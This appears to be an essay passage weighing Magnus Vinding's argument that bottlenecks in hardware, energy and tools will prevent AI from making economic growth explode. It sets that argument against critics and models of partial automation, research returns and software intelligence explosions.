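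Vinding's bolder prediction from the same evidence, that large AI models would improve more slowly within a few years, was wrong. He cited rising costs, slow memory and a limited supply of good training text, which he thought companies would probably exhaust before 2026. According to Wiblin, Epoch AI's index of about 40 tests shows progress speeding up two- to threefold from September 2024, when companies began releasing models trained to reason at length. He mentions other ways of reading the data that show a smaller acceleration, but none that shows a slowdown. Companies partly got around the shortage of text by training models on tasks, such as programming, where a computer can check the answer.

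Vinding accepted that engineers might find ways around these obstacles, but thought they were unlikely to do so quickly enough to keep up the pace of the previous decade.

Vinding was right to think it unlikely that American or world output would more than double by 2027. The World Bank's figures and forecasts put world output in 2027 about 15 percent above its 2022 level. To double by then, it would have to grow by nearly 80 percent in 2027 alone. The IMF expects the American economy to grow by 2.3 percent this year and next. Vinding deserves only a little credit for his forecast, since someone who shared Karnofsky's view of the century could easily have made the same one.

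## Would AI that improves AI make growth explode?

Vinding thinks so much new computing power has done so little for growth because progress depends less on thinking than people assume, as he argues in *Reflections on Intelligence*. If he is right, the other things growth requires would still limit it, even with machines that far outthink humans.

### Minds and tools

Researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In everyday speech the word means something narrower, roughly what an IQ test measures. Vinding thinks forecasts of an intelligence explosion switch from the narrow meaning to the broad one. He writes that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would drive no faster and people would have no more energy to use. People might improve their machines sooner, but their existing machines would still limit how quickly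 they could do it.

On this view, the ability to achieve goals belongs mostly to a civilization and its tools. In *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, a review of the book, Kaj Sotala explains that Vinding counts language, vocal cords, inherited ideas and the division of labour as tools, along with machines. Nobody could make a laptop, or even a pencil, alone.

As evidence, Vinding notes that human brains have hardly improved in 20,000 years, while human abilities have changed enormously. He credits tools and culture with most of the change. But the population also grew at least several-hundredfold over that time, and more people had more ideas. AI systems can be copied, so they could add vast numbers of minds as well as better ones. This history gives little reason to think that adding them would have only a modest effect.

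Vinding also points out that tools have long helped to build better tools. His example, borrowed from the software engineer Ramez Naam, is Intel, which designs its chips on computers. Faster chips allow better simulations and let design software do more of the engineers' work. Intel has therefore been improving itself for decades, yet its growth slowed as it became larger. Vinding adds that a million times as many programmers would soon run short of hardware and energy, and then face the familiar task of growing the whole economy.

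The example refutes the idea that self-improvement must always lead to explosive growth. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if machines replaced the engineers, because Intel still needs hundreds of people to design each chip, and a faster chip doesn't produce more engineers.

### Two models of progress

In his 2022 post, Vinding describes two models of how progress works. In Model 1, human thinking is by far the main bottleneck. Machines overtake people quite suddenly at the abilities that matter for growth, perhaps within months or weeks, and the economy then doubles on a similar timescale. In Model 2, human thinking is one important bottleneck among many, so machines overtake people over decades or even centuries, and growth roughly follows existing trends.

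Vinding favours Model 2, partly because computers have been vastly better than people at calculation since about 1950. They have since taken on more and more of the work of science and engineering, while world growth has fallen. If human thinking were the main bottleneck, he argues, growth should have risen. He calls this weak evidence, and asks why the next abilities machines acquire should matter so much more than the earlier ones.

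A commenter asked about a third possibility, in which individual minds are a modest part of our ability to achieve goals and machines overtake them without a sudden jump, as in Model 2, but growth still explodes once machines do enough of the work. Vinding agreed that Model 2 doesn't rule this out, though he thought it made an explosion much less likely. His two models therefore leave out the position his critics most often defend.

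### One system or a whole economy

Vinding's argument about tools works best against FOOM. To outgrow the world, an AI system would have to replace the world's suppliers or keep trading with them. Hanson made a related point in 2008, in the post that opens the book of his debate with Yudkowsky. He noted that tools often improve one another in cycles, and that some sets of tools are especially good at it. Such cycles are a normal part of economic growth.

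Vinding also stresses that much of the economy depends on unwritten knowledge, such as how to turn the right knobs on an oil rig. A machine would have to learn it by trial and error. Sotala found this less convincing than it would have been a few years earlier, because recognizing patterns in data was becoming one of AI's strengths. He expected businesses to install more sensors and reorganize so that AI could learn their work. By the time fully general AI arrived, much of this knowledge might no longer exist only in people's heads.

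Even if no single AI system could race ahead, a community of them might. Sotala describes a scenario by the writer J. Storrs Hall in which AI systems trade with people at first, then increasingly with one another because people are too slow. To a mind running a thousand times faster than ours, an hour of human work would seem to take about six weeks. Hall imagined such a community growing from the equivalent of 30,000 people to 5 billion in a decade, doubling about every seven months. AI computing capacity happens to be doubling at the same rate today, according to Epoch AI's estimate.

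The community would still need factories, and a commenter on Sotala's review argued that slow manufacturing and transport rule out a takeoff within minutes or days and might stretch it over decades. This is a good objection to the most extreme form of FOOM, but an economy could take ten years to transform itself and still grow explosively by Davidson's standard.

### Why partial automation can mislead

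Vinding's question about the next abilities has a simple mathematical answer. Suppose a job consists of steps that must follow one another, and machines make a share *p* of the work instant. The job then gets done 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. Automating 50 percent of the work doubles the speed, 90 percent multiplies it by 10, and 99 percent multiplies it by 100.

Going from 98 to 99 percent automation therefore has the same proportional effect as automating the first half. If machines took seventy years to take over that first half, they would add only about one percentage point a year to growth, which slower population growth or scarcer discoveries could easily hide. So growth could be disappointing for decades, despite impressive machines, and still explode later.

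The same formula also supports Vinding's case. If a tenth of the work can't be sped up, the whole can never go more than ten times faster, however capable the AI is. Karnofsky, who expects far more from AI than Vinding does, acknowledges the problem in his blog post *Weak Point in Most Important Century Full Automation*. He writes that AI that fell slightly short of doing everything could have dramatically smaller effects, and that even AI that did all the work of scientists might have to wait for the results of real-world experiments.

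So the two sides disagree less about the past than about what will remain once machines can do nearly all mental work.

### Chips, energy and efficiency

Vinding expects physical bottlenecks to remain. Many machines are already so efficient that engineers can't improve them much. He quotes Murphy's list of technologies that often run at around 90 percent efficiency, including electric motors, pumps and power lines. Elsewhere he puts most machines and energy technologies at 15 to 40 percent of their physical maximum, which leaves room for their efficiency to double once or twice.

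Another commenter called Murphy's list "seriously cherry picked" and offered other examples. When it is 10°C colder outside than inside, a perfect heat pump would deliver about 30 units of heat for each unit of electricity, while real ones deliver about four. Crops in a typical field turn only about 0.1 percent of sunlight into food. Murphy treats heat pumps as an exception in *Heat Pumps Work Miracles* (2012), where he writes that many other uses of energy are within a factor of two of their limits. Vinding replied that he hadn't meant Murphy's examples to be representative, and pointed out that some great advances, such as sending messages around the Earth at the speed of light, can't happen twice.

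Neither list is much evidence for or against a growth explosion. A perfect heat pump would cut heating bills by almost nine-tenths, but only once, and that would hardly make the economy explode. Even if electric motors can't become any more efficient, people can still build a billion more of them or invent something that makes them unnecessary.

The first commenter expected growth to come mainly from building more. Raising and training a person takes about twenty years, and investors can't pay for more people in the hope of a return, but they can pay for more robots once robots can do the same work. Vinding doubted that production would speed up so much. The number of robots in use was growing by about 12 percent a year, and if each robot contributed fewer new ideas over time, the economy might grow no faster than that. The commenter answered that demand for a technology can jump once it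 overtakes its rivals, so its earlier growth is a poor guide to its later growth.

The commenter was right about AI chips, whose total computing power has since grown far faster than Vinding expected. Factories, mines and power stations are harder to multiply. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* concedes that today's technology could not expand the stock of physical capital tenfold in ten years at a bearable cost. But it argues that economics sets no limit on how productive new machines can be, and cites South Korea, whose capital stock once grew by about 13 percent a year. However, a country that is catching up can buy machines that already exist, and 13 percent is less than half of Davidson's threshold.

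Energy is probably Vinding's best example. He notes that energy use and the world economy have grown closely together, and sees no reason why better software should greatly increase the number of power stations. An economy that doubled every year would need to double its energy supply almost as often, unless most of the growth came from things that use little energy.

An intelligence explosion might not require any new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* proposes a loop in which AI systems improve the software that runs on existing chips. Whether that could work depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

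### When ideas get harder to find

Vinding cites evidence that innovations per person have declined and that American productivity growth has slowed even as the number of researchers has risen sharply. Economists often model this by having technology *A* grow at a yearly rate proportional to *S*^λ · *A*^(−β), where *S* is research effort.

The exponent λ measures how much additional research effort speeds up progress. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work or queue for the same equipment. With λ = 0.6, 100 times as much effort makes progress about 16 times as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If β is positive and research effort stays the same, growth slows.

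But AI could make research effort grow along with technology. If better software lets the same chips run proportionally more or better AI researchers, *S* rises in step with *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Growth then speeds up if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal and slows if λ is smaller. So growth can accelerate even if ideas get harder to find, as Vinding says they do, because research effort can rise even faster.

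Davidson relied on this kind of loop in his 2021 report. He argued that AI could restore the link between output and ideas that falling birth rates had broken, because more output could again lead to more researchers, now in the form of AI. He also found that many standard models of recent growth predict an explosion if machines can replace workers well enough, because output can be invested in more machines, which produce more output.

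Vinding had pointed out that most economists don't expect growth to explode. Davidson reports a survey in which every expert thought it 90 percent likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. He adds that the researchers had shown these experts growth figures only for the twentieth century and had not asked them about advanced AI. So although the survey is good evidence of what economists expected by default, it gives little reason to think they had considered and rejected the argument that AI improving AI would make growth explode.

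For software, Forethought uses the ratio *r* = λ/β, which must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. Davidson estimated *r* from past progress, then lowered the estimate, partly because researchers had been getting ever more hardware and may have been making the easiest discoveries at each new scale. With a fixed stock of chips, they would run out of easy discoveries sooner. His median estimate is about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

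Those values describe completely different futures. The table takes λ as 0.6 and assumes that the ratio stays constant.

| Ratio *r* | β | Each doubling of software takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 87 percent longer than the last |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 7 percent less time than the last |
| 3.6 | 0.17 | 26 percent less time than the last |

At the median estimate, progress accelerates gently at first, and a modest error in the estimate would mean it slows down instead. Davidson and Houlden, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, also account for an initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research and for limits on how good software can get. They see about a 60 percent chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

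The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argues that research has rarely produced lasting acceleration, because ideas get harder to find and bottlenecks remain. He also notes that in tasks such as chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in performance. This matters for Forethought's estimates because an explosion in effective compute might bring a much smaller improvement in what AI can do.

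### Economists on bottlenecks

For growth to explode, faster progress in software would also have to spread to the rest of the economy. Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed Davidson's report, thinks 30 percent growth is "very unlikely" because things become cheap as people get better at making them. Spending then shifts toward whatever is still slow and expensive to produce. Farming, for example, has shrunk from about half of the economy to a few percent, even though a single combine in Illinois once harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours.

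Jones doubts that even complete automation would make growth explode. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but adding more of them doesn't get anyone across town faster, and may cause traffic jams. Someone would have to invent a much faster way to travel. AI might invent one, but if it needed a larger particle collider to test a theory, it would have to wait for people or machines to build it.

Davidson replied that output could rise enormously without such changes. If everyone consumed as much as people who now spend a million dollars a year, average income would rise about a hundredfold, which would take 18 years at 30 percent growth. He thought this would need little new infrastructure, which is hard to believe because rich people spend a lot on large houses, travel and other people's time. His other example is better. Expert medical advice, teaching and legal help are scarce today, and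 AI could supply them in huge quantities before their falling price made them a small part of the economy.

More recent work by economists allows for faster growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) find that the productivity of machines at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of workers. Automation therefore raises growth by moving tasks to machines, while the remaining tasks become "weak links" that limit growth. The reply *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in their fastest scenario. It forecasts at least 30 percent by then, mainly because it expects automation to happen sooner.

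An economy growing at 13 percent a year would double in less than six years. This growth would not count as an explosion by either Davidson's or Vinding's definition, but it is more than twice the growth rate of the 1960s. So even if bottlenecks prevent an explosion, Vinding could still be wrong about peak growth.

### Faster research and faster growth

Even inside an AI company, handing a large share of the research to AI might not speed it up much at first. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly, but the steps had to be done one after another, the research would go only about a third faster.

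The same would be true of ordinary software. If writing code were a third of the work of releasing a program, even instant coding would make releases only 1.5 times as fast.

Cases like these fit Vinding's claim that speeding up one part of a process moves the delay elsewhere. But much of the remaining work in software is reviewing code, testing it and deciding what to build. AI may also learn to do these mostly mental tasks, whereas the bottlenecks Vinding stresses most are in hardware and energy. A commenter on Vinding's 2022 post suggested another limit, the time people need to decide which new things they want, however fast AI can make them. But the commenter agreed that growth could probably get much faster before reaching that limit.
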